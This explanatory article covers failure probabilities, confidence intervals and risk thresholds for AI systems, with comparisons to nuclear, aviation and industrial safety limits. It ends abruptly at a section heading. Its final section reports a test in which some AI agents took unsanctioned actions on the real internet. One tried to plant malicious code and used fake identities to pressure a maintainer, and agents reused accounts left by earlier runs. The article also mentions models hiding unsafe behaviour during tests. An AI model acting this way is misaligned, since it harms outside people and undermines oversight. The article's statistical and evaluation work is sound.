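# Probabilistic safety thresholds and tail-risk reporting for AI systems

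## What does a failure probability for a deployed AI system mean?

A failure probability is the chance of a defined failure per stated unit of use. Probabilistic safety thresholds and tail-risk reporting both start from it, and researchers have begun to ask for both for AI systems such as chatbots, coding agents and driverless cars. A probabilistic safety threshold is a limit fixed in advance, such as a ceiling on the yearly chance of a fatal accident. Probabilistic safety assessment, which nuclear power and aviation have relied on for decades, estimates how often a system will fail and how much damage its failures will do, and compares those estimates with such limits. Tail-risk reporting is the publication of estimates for the rarest and worst outcomes, which form the tail of the range of possible harm.

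A chatbot that fails on one query in a million and answers a million queries a day fails once a day on average. If the failures are independent (one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely), the chance of a day without any failure is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63% on any given day and more than 99.9% over a week.

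The 63% chance of a failure on a given day assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that they come in bursts of a hundred, because one bad document in a shared database spoils a hundred answers. The average is still one failure a day, but a burst arrives only about one day in a hundred, so the chance of any failure on a given day drops to about 1%. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) lists several ways real chatbot failures can be correlated: requests share users, retrieved documents, caches and servers, and earlier answers feed into later prompts.

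### The event, the unit and the mix of uses

Advertising this chatbot as "99.9999% safe" would tell customers almost nothing, because the slogan comes with no definition of failure, no specification of the operating conditions and no documented evidence. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only with all three.

A failure probability's meaning depends on which event counts as a failure. A failure might be a wrong date or a leaked medical record, and it need not hurt anyone. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, supplies the usual vocabulary. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an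 event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including near misses. A chatbot's wrong drug dose is a hazard if a pharmacist catches it and an incident if the patient takes it and falls ill. A system that fails once in a million queries could therefore produce one hazard per million queries but only one incident per billion.

A failure probability also depends on the unit used to report it. If a chatbot fails once per million queries, a conversation of twenty queries has a one in 50,000 chance of containing a failure, and a person who asks ten questions a day has about a 0.36% chance of encountering one within a year.

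The expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by exposure, the amount of use over which failures can occur. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur", and their main case shows that a count of failures can mislead without it. They estimated how many conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm ended with a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them. The count rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Exposure, meaning all conversations of that kind, rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. These numbers are rough because the calculation extrapolates from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every chatbot on the market,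 and Mengesha and colleagues rate their own confidence as medium. Pan and colleagues observe that records of AI failures rarely include exposure, so most provide a count of failures but not a rate.

Then there is the usage distribution, the mix of inputs and conditions under which someone states a failure probability. Software engineers call it the operational profile. The overall failure probability is an average over kinds of query, each weighted by its share of the traffic:

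p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where w is the share of a kind of query and p with a subscript is the chance of failure on that kind. Say the chatbot fails on one ordinary query in ten million, but on one question about drug doses in ten thousand. If dose questions make up 0.9% of the traffic, p comes out almost exactly at one in a million. Move the same chatbot to a hospital, where they make up 9%, and p is about nine in a million. Nobody has changed a line of code.

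Zhao cites a result from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Someone who can choose the mix of questions from the two sets can get any average score between those figures.

A list of known faults is a poor guide to the failure probability. Zhao describes a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. Test suites built to expose faults deliberately overrepresent hard cases, so the share of tests a system fails is a poor estimate of its failure rate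 in service until someone reweights the results by how often each kind of case occurs in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this reweighting for AI systems in general.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this method on Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests concerning self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content, scores that look similar. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share not refused by how often such requests appear in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and got about one query in 100,000 for self-harm and seven in 100,000 for hate. Two other rows of the same table do not follow from the formula and are best ignored. The method assumes that ordinary users phrase their requests much as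 the benchmark does, which is doubtful, but it does give a number per query of actual use.

### Probability, confidence and severity

Zhao gives a hypothetical acceptance rule for a customer-support chatbot. The operator accepts the system, for billing disputes only, if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5% per conversation. The 2.5% is a limit on how often the system may fail at that severity. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence and does not depend on how good the chatbot is. Severity is the size of the harm; on Zhao's hypothetical scale, level 3 might include disclosing a customer's private account details. Reports about AI systems often confuse these three quantities, and a sentence such as "we are 99% sure it is safe" could refer to any of them.

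A confidence interval is a range that analysts compute from test results using a procedure with a known success rate. If testers draw 10,000 queries at random from real traffic and the chatbot fails on 100, the observed frequency is 1%, and the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% (very small counts need other formulas). The 95% confidence level describes the procedure. If many teams each drew their own 10,000 queries, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true failure probability. It does not mean that the truth has a 95% chance of lying between 0.8% and 1.2%, though people often read it that way. An upper confidence bound is the one-sided version, a value that lies above the truth in 95% of repetitions. The interval's width also depends on which parts of the test the testers imagine repeating. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from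 the US standards institute, separates a model's accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has the wider interval because it also accounts for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked.

To compute a Bayesian credible interval, the analyst starts with a prior distribution, which spreads belief over the possible failure probabilities before any test, and updates it on the results using Bayes' rule. A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the updated belief. Given the prior, the true failure probability has a 95% chance of lying inside it, which is what most readers think a confidence interval means. With 100 failures in 10,000 tests and a prior that treats all values as equally likely, the range is again about 0.8% to 1.2%. With few failures, the two methods can give different ranges,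 and the result may depend mainly on the choice of prior. Papers do not always distinguish the two terms. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for evaluating AI systems, uses "confidence interval" for some ranges while acknowledging that they are technically credible intervals.

Severity gets the least attention. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, while only 36 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm. They also advise against calling such a proportion a "probability", and prefer "empirical rate" or "observed frequency". *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts the definition of risk in the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which combines the probability of harm with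 its severity. A pass rate leaves out severity. Suppose two chatbots each fail once in a million queries. Every failure of the first costs $10, while 999 in 1,000 failures of the second cost nothing and the other costs $10,000. The chatbots have the same failure probability and the same average loss, but differ in the tail of their loss distributions.

### The normal distribution and its tail

The usual starting point for describing a tail is the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. Its mean and standard deviation determine its shape and position, and the standard deviation measures the typical distance from the mean. The normal distribution is common because a sum of many independent contributions, such as the number of failures in a day, is close to normally distributed if no single contribution dominates, almost regardless of how each contribution is distributed. This result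 is called the central limit theorem.

If a more common failure occurs in one query in ten thousand, at the same million queries a day, the daily count has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the distribution lies, and an exceedance probability is the chance of a result above a given value.

| Failures in a day | Standard deviations above the mean | Share of days below (quantile) | Exceedance probability | About one day in |
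|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 6 |
| 120 | 2 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 44 |
| 130 | 3 | 99.87% | 0.13% | 740 |
| 140 | 4 | 99.997% | 0.003% | 32,000 |
| 150 | 5 | 99.99997% | 0.00003% | 3.5 million |

So 120 is the 97.7% quantile, and its exceedance probability is the remaining 2.3%. The tail is very thin: with each additional ten failures, the exceedance probability falls by a larger factor, from three at the first step to more than a hundred at the last.

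It is also slightly wrong, because the central limit theorem approximates the middle of a distribution better than its far end. For independent failures, an exact calculation gives more than 150 in a day about once in 800,000 days, over four times as often as the bell curve predicts. The table no longer holds if the failures are not independent. If the same failures came in bursts of a hundred, a day with 200 or more would occur about once in four days. Sizes of harm, unlike counts of independent failures, can also have heavy tails, in which a few extreme events dominate the total.

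### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

Even if engineers knew that the chatbot's failure probability was exactly one in a million, they could not say how many failures would occur tomorrow. This is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether the probability is in fact one in a million is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether complete information would remove the uncertainty, as it would for epistemic but not aleatory uncertainty.

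Evidence can remove ignorance about a chatbot's failure rate, but not the chance that remains once the rate is known. Suppose the engineers think the true rate is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a hundred thousand. The chance of a failure tomorrow is about 10% at the lower rate and practically 100% at the higher one. They could average these and announce 55%, which is right in neither case. But a single day without failures would nearly settle which rate is correct, since a chatbot with the higher rate would have such a day only once in 22,000.

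Lack of knowledge is the main source of uncertainty about new AI systems. Touzet and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of historical data, large gaps in risk analysis, the limited access of outside researchers and, above all, the way developers make these models. Training fits billions of internal values to data, so no one has a design from which to predict what the model will do, and behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere. In the earlier examples, sampling error in a test of 10,000 queries changed the estimate by a fifth, while a wrong guess about the share of dose questions changed it by a factor of nine. More tests drawn from the wrong mix would not have revealed that mistake. As Pan and colleagues stress, the evidence also becomes outdated whenever someone changes the model, its documents or its tools.

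*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by how far anyone can observe and test them. When a system exists and testers can check it directly, chance may be the main source of uncertainty. For systems nobody has built yet, especially those without precedent, the main source is lack of knowledge. A deployed chatbot falls between these cases because it exists but no one can test it exhaustively. An interval from a well-drawn sample is useful for its everyday failures, but it leaves out most of the uncertainty about rare and severe ones, which may never occur in a test.

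Failure probability is harder to define for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using web pages and software tools. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent can meet any page, tool or instruction, so it has no fixed distribution of demands over which to average a failure rate. Strictly, it has no failure probability until someone assumes a usage distribution. Zhao's remedy for an uncertain mix of demands is to use a set of plausible mixes and report the range of results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends a similar approach whenever knowledge is limited. An evaluator might put the chance of inaccurate output between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%, and describe how strong the supporting knowledge is. Reporting a range is more honest than giving a single figure, but the range still covers only the failures the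 evaluator thought to define. *Dark Speculation* (2025) warns that with the most advanced AI, people cannot even conceive of all the relevant events.

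## How small a probability of harm counts as safe enough?

Once engineers have defined a failure and chosen a unit, somebody has to decide how often that failure may happen. Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and chemical plants published numerical answers decades ago, and writers on AI often cite them. The figures refer to different events (damage to a reactor core, the loss of an aircraft, the death of someone living nearby), and people who quote them tend to leave out the conditions attached.

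### Reactors, aircraft and automatic shut-offs

The central figure in US nuclear regulation is the frequency of damage to a reactor's core, which may or may not hurt anyone. NRC (1997), a staff paper from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, proposes limiting core damage to once in 10,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁴ a year for one reactor) and large early releases of radioactive material to once in 100,000. The staff called these limits subsidiary objectives because they stand in for the Commission's public health goals, which are harder to check for each plant.

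The NRC uses the figures to judge changes that an operator wants to make to a plant. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, it will consider a change that adds less than one in a million per reactor-year to the core damage frequency, even if nobody has calculated the plant's total. If the change adds between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator has to show that the total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. It describes these boundaries as "indicative values only", and its reviewers examine a result more closely as it nears a boundary. A hundred reactors, each with a core damage frequency of exactly one in 10,000 per reactor-year, would together still have about a 33% chance of at least one damaged core in forty years.

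The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains in *AC 25.1309-1B* that each catastrophic failure condition should have an average probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less. A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. Less severe failures have looser limits: 10⁻⁷ for those that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for those that might cause lesser injuries.

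The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. Checking the total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft, so they assumed that there were at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of the limit, or one per billion flight hours. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older European counterpart of the FAA text, states that this assumption was made "arbitrarily".

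A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million flight hours. A single failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur an average of 0.09 times in that span, which fits the FAA's verbal standard that nobody should expect it during the life of the whole fleet. A hundred such conditions would cause an average of nine accidents. The FAA also wants designs in which no single failure is catastrophic, whatever its probability, and it will not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the failure can happen. It does not treat the figures as goals for the accident rate.

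IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety controls, covers devices such as the circuit that shuts a valve when pressure climbs too high. The standard defines four safety integrity levels, each spanning a factor of ten. For a control that has to act no more than once a year, the measure is the average chance that it fails dangerously when it is needed. That chance is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at level 1, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. For a control in frequent or continuous use, the measure is dangerous failures per hour, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at level 1 and from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Confusing the two scales is dangerous because the same chance of failure per demand leads to many more failures when demands are frequent. A level 4 valve control that has to act once a year would fail, on average, once in 10,000 to 100,000 years. A chatbot filter with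 the same chance of failure per demand, facing a thousand dangerous requests a day, would miss one every 10 to 100 days on average.

### Tolerable risk to one person and to many

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sets limits on the yearly risk of death. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. A yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as very low for both groups.

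Between those limits a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. This means the operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, values an avoided death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices and mentions ten as a suggested upper value for the ratio of cost to benefit. If a hundred neighbours of a plant each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, a measure that halves the risk saves an average of 0.005 lives a year, worth about £8,000. At a ratio of ten, the operator might have to spend up to about £80,000 a year on it.

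HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate among construction workers was about 1 in 21,000, well below the limit. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year, which is below even the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

A limit on each person's risk does not limit total deaths. An AI product that gave each of 100 million users a one in a million chance of dying each year would kill a hundred people a year on average, even though HSE considers that level of individual risk very low. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for accidents with many victims. For a single major industrial activity, it regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

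That number comes from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, rather than from a theory of acceptable risk. Parliament discussed the plants' risks, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. The Concorde figure likewise started from aviation's existing accident rate. In both cases, officials turned a level of danger that society already tolerated into a standard. AI has no comparable record of severe accidents to start from.

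### Judging accidents of every size with an F-N curve

A limit at 50 deaths does not determine the limits for accidents that kill 10 or 500 people. To compare accidents of different sizes, analysts draw an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people against N, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes.

A hypothetical chemical site has three possible accidents. One kills 5 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, one kills 60 at 1 in 10,000, and one kills 400 at 1 in 20,000. The curve is cumulative, so F for 5 or more deaths is the sum of all three frequencies, 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00005 = 0.00115, or about 1 in 870 a year. For 60 or more deaths, F is 0.00015, or about 1 in 6,700, and for 400 or more it is 1 in 20,000.

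The HSE guidance on chemical hazards extends the 50-death criterion to other sizes with a straight line of slope −1, and it puts the broadly acceptable line a hundred times lower. On logarithmic scales, a slope of −1 means that F must fall tenfold when N rises tenfold. With a slope of −2 it must fall a hundredfold. The two limit lines through HSE's point are:

F = 0.01 / N (slope −1)

F = 0.5 / N² (slope −2)

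| Deaths (N) | Frequency of N or more deaths at the site | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 60 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 7,200 |
| 400 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 320,000 |

The site meets the 50-death criterion, since 1 in 6,700 is lower than 1 in 5,000. But its largest accident is twice as frequent as the slope of −1 allows, and sixteen times as frequent as the slope of −2 allows.

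Both lines allow an accident with 50 or more deaths once in 5,000 years. For 500 or more deaths, the line with a slope of −1 allows one accident in 50,000 years, and the line with a slope of −2 allows one in 500,000. With a slope of −1, frequency times deaths stays at 0.01 a year, so an accident ten times larger counts as ten times worse. With a slope of −2, it counts as a hundred times worse, and the product falls to 0.001. Analysts call this extra strictness scale aversion.

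There are reasons to want the steeper line, since a disaster can overwhelm hospitals and destroy trust in ways that the same number of scattered deaths would not. But a regulator who followed it would spend more to prevent one accident killing 500 people than to prevent ten accidents killing 50 each. HSE noted that research had questioned explicit scale aversion, and came to prefer expected deaths per year as its measure. The steeper line is also less strict for small accidents, as the first row of the table shows.

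The line with a slope of −1 limits expected deaths only if the largest possible accident is known. Adding up F for every value of N gives the expected deaths a year, and along this line each tenfold range of N adds about 0.023. A site exactly on the line has 0.075 expected deaths a year if the largest possible accident kills 1,000 people, and 0.14 if it kills a million. The largest plausible accident at a chemical plant can be estimated because the plant stores a known quantity of chlorine near a known number of houses.

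### From a yearly limit to a limit per query

HSE warns that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations. It can still illustrate what a yearly limit would demand of a chatbot. The conversion is a division:

p = L / n

where L is the yearly limit, n the number of queries in a year and p the largest permitted chance that one query leads to the harm. A chatbot with a million queries a day handles 365 million a year. If L is 1 in 5,000, p is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³, or one in 1.8 trillion queries. If failures come in bursts, this limit is merely stricter than it needs to be.

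No tester can run trillions of queries, but a developer can split the permitted probability of an accident into steps. Suppose only one failure in a million leads to an accident on this scale, because someone has to act on the bad answer and several other protections have to fail. The permitted failure probability is then one in 1.8 million queries, which sounds manageable. But most of the safety now depends on the one-in-a-million assumption, which no test of the chatbot can check.

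If use grows to 10 million queries a day and the developer doesn't change the model, the yearly risk rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. Even a developer who launches at a quarter of the limit will reach it in a year if use doubles every six months. When use triples in a year, as Mengesha and colleagues estimated for chatbot conversations about suicidal thoughts, the failure rate has to fall by two thirds to keep the number of failures constant.

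The choice of unit therefore determines whether total risk can rise with use. With a limit per flight hour, airlines can double their flights without breaching it, although accidents also double. A limit per query would give AI developers the same freedom. A yearly limit would require them to make the system safer as its use grows, or to restrict use. Somebody would also have to divide the total allowed risk between companies, and then between the ways in which each company's models could cause a disaster. The Concorde officials solved a similar problem by dividing by a hundred. Without such a division, ten developers could each receive a limit of 1 in 5,000, and the public would face a risk of up to about 1 in 500.

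### What AI rules and developers use

A risk threshold limits the probability of a stated harm, while a capability threshold limits what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that companies building the most advanced models did not seem to use risk thresholds in their major decisions about development and release. Where these companies had defined which models were too risky to release, they had based the definition on capabilities.

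The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create known biological threats. The definition leaves out how many people might try, how many would succeed, and what chance of an attack OpenAI would accept.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must write and justify acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and must allow a safety margin. The criteria normally define tiers of risk by model capabilities, and may also include estimates of the risk itself. A developer could therefore include a probability, but the Code does not require one and sets no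 number itself.

American state laws define the size of the harm. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, when legislators first passed it in 2025, but later amendments brought it close to the Californian law.

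In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says his group counts a terrorist incident involving AI as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The group chose those figures because some frontier AI laws use them.

Neither state law contains a numerical probability. California's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries is close to HSE's, which counts only deaths, but HSE also attaches a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The words "foreseeable and material" exclude far-fetched risks, but a developer who estimates a risk at 1 in 5,000 could not tell from them whether that is too high. The laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and that requirement does not depend on a numerical limit.

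### Arguments over a numerical limit

Probabilities make different dangers comparable. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, but one serves a thousand vetted laboratories and the other serves a hundred million anonymous users. A measure of capability alone would rate the models equally dangerous, while a probability of harm would also reflect the number of users, their intentions and the quality of the safeguards. A regulator could then compare that probability with the risk from a chemical plant or add it to the risk from other models.

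The other main argument is accountability, because a company that has published a limit cannot quietly decide that the risk is acceptable after all once it has a finished model and faces pressure from a competitor. HSE met resistance to publishing such numbers for nuclear power. Many experts thought the estimates were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand, and others said that public discussion would only provoke objections. HSE replied that many people were worried and that the public ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks.

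The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the probabilities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, accepts aviation's 10⁻⁹ as an analogy but rejects any such target for AI alignment, the problem of making highly capable systems behave acceptably even under adversarial conditions. He argues that the field lacks the base rates from past accidents, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make a numerical threshold meaningful. Capable systems accept a practically unlimited range of inputs, and advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during tests. Navaie instead takes from aviation the rule that evidence should be stronger the more severe and irreversible the possible failure.

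That is a strong case against approving a model because its estimated risk falls just under a limit, but a weaker case against having the limit. Ministers could say what danger they would tolerate at Canvey Island because that was a decision about values, and people can make the same kind of decision about AI before anyone can measure the risk. Without reliable estimates, though, no one can determine whether a particular model complies with the limit.

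Developers could also game a limit, since they would usually produce the estimates themselves. Under the aviation rule, an engineer could split a catastrophic failure condition at 5 × 10⁻⁹ into five conditions at 10⁻⁹, each of which would pass. An AI developer could split its scenarios in the same way, or assume a mix of users that lowers the estimate. A company could also game a capability threshold by testing its model half-heartedly and reporting that the model didn't show the dangerous skill.

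False precision is a problem even where data are good. The FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the nominal 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" it, and the NRC stresses that calculated frequencies depend on the assumptions and approximations in the plant model. For a new AI system, two careful analysts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred, and reporting a figure to two decimal places would hide that. HSE's policy in such cases is to demand stricter measures as uncertainty grows, and sometimes to give more weight to the severity of the possible consequences than to their likelihood. On that reasoning, a capability threshold is a sensible precaution when the probability is little more than a guess.

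### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide what probability of harm is acceptable, then use that risk threshold to work out which capabilities are too dangerous without particular safeguards. The company would base its release decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities.

This example uses invented numbers to derive a capability threshold from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose the acceptable chance of a model making possible a biological attack that kills 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts estimate that 20 people a year would seriously seek such help and that safeguards would stop 95% of them, leaving one person a year. To stay within the limit, the model's help can raise that person's chance of success by at most 1 in 5,000. Experts judge that a model able to explain textbook material would raise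 it by 1 in 100,000, and a model able to correct mistakes in laboratory work by 1 in 100. The capability threshold therefore belongs between those two skills. The company could still release the model with laboratory skills if its safeguards stopped 99.9% of attempts, because 20 × 0.001 × 0.01 is 1 in 5,000.

US nuclear regulators similarly use core damage, which engineers can analyse plant by plant, in place of deaths among the public. They have decades of experience connecting the two, whereas the connection between a model's laboratory skills and an attack rests on expert judgement about events that have hardly ever happened. An error at any step in that reasoning carries over into the capability threshold. If 200 people would try instead of 20, the model with the better safeguards exceeds the limit tenfold. But an outsider who thinks 20 is too low can dispute the figure and calculate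 how far the threshold should move, which isn't possible when a company picks its capability threshold by judgement alone.

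## How much do counts of failures in testing prove?

The most direct way to estimate a failure probability is to run the system many times and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is often zero, and people can easily overestimate what that proves.

### Zero failures and the rule of three

Suppose testers draw 300 queries at random from a chatbot's real traffic, and the chatbot handles all of them correctly. If its failure probability is p and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 4.9% for a chatbot that fails on 1% of queries and 74% for one that fails on 0.1%.

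The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The bound is therefore approximately

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 300 clean tests, the approximation gives 1% and the exact formula gives 0.994%, so the result supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but not a much stronger one. A chatbot that handles a million queries a day could meet that claim and still fail almost 10,000 times a day.

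Supporting "below one in a million" takes about three million clean tests, and more if any of them fail.

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound after n tests | Tests needed to support "below one in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

The testers have to choose n in advance. If they keep testing until the bound looks good, or fix a fault and then leave it out of the count, the procedure no longer has a 95% success rate.

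### Why the usual error bar fails

The standard error bar for a proportion comes from the normal approximation. With an observed failure frequency f, the 95% interval is

f ± 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n)

If f is zero, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, but 300 tests without a failure don't prove that the chatbot never fails. If a chatbot fails on one query in a thousand, 74% of teams running 300 tests would see no failures and get this interval, which excludes the true rate. The "95%" interval would therefore contain the true rate only about 26% of the time. A team that saw one failure would get an interval from −0.3% to 1.0%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

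Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulated tests of language models to check confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT). The models' true success rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is mild because most of the simulated models failed often. The paper's full title warns against using the method with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints", but for rare failures the expected number of failures matters more than the number of tests. A system that fails once in 10,000 tests on average has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 tests without a failure.

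The exact alternative is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly. If k failures occur in n tests, the lower limit is the failure probability that would give a 2.5% chance of k or more failures, and the upper limit is the one that would give a 2.5% chance of k or fewer. For no failures in 300 tests, the interval runs from 0% to 1.2%. Its upper limit is higher than the rule of three's because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error on that side.

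Clopper-Pearson 95% intervals contain the true failure probability at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they are wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer the Wilson interval, a corrected version of the normal formula that stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian credible interval. With a uniform prior (all failure probabilities equally likely), k failures in n tests give the failure probability a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. After 300 clean tests, the 95% upper bound from this distribution is 0.99%, almost the same as the 1% given by the rule of three.

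Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0% and 100%, and gives a bound of 0.64% after the same tests. The uniform prior is less neutral than it sounds. Before any testing, it assigns a 99% probability to the chatbot failing on more than 1% of queries, and few people would launch a product if they believed that.

### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on 122 runs in which AI agents tried to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, a count small enough to need an exact confidence interval. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities it had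 created to pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The observed frequency is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. The normal formula gives 3.3% to 13.1%. Both intervals apply to repeats of the same exercise, with the same models in the same proportions, and not to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI acknowledges that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

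Even within the test, 8.2% is an average over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Frequency | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.07% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

If AISI had given Mythos 5 twice as many runs, the combined figure would probably have been higher. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 122 runs therefore contain less information than 122 independent ones, and an interval that accounted for this would be wider by an amount nobody can calculate from the count alone.

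The count does prove that the behaviour is possible, and one run would have been enough for that.

### Related questions, changed models and the wrong inputs

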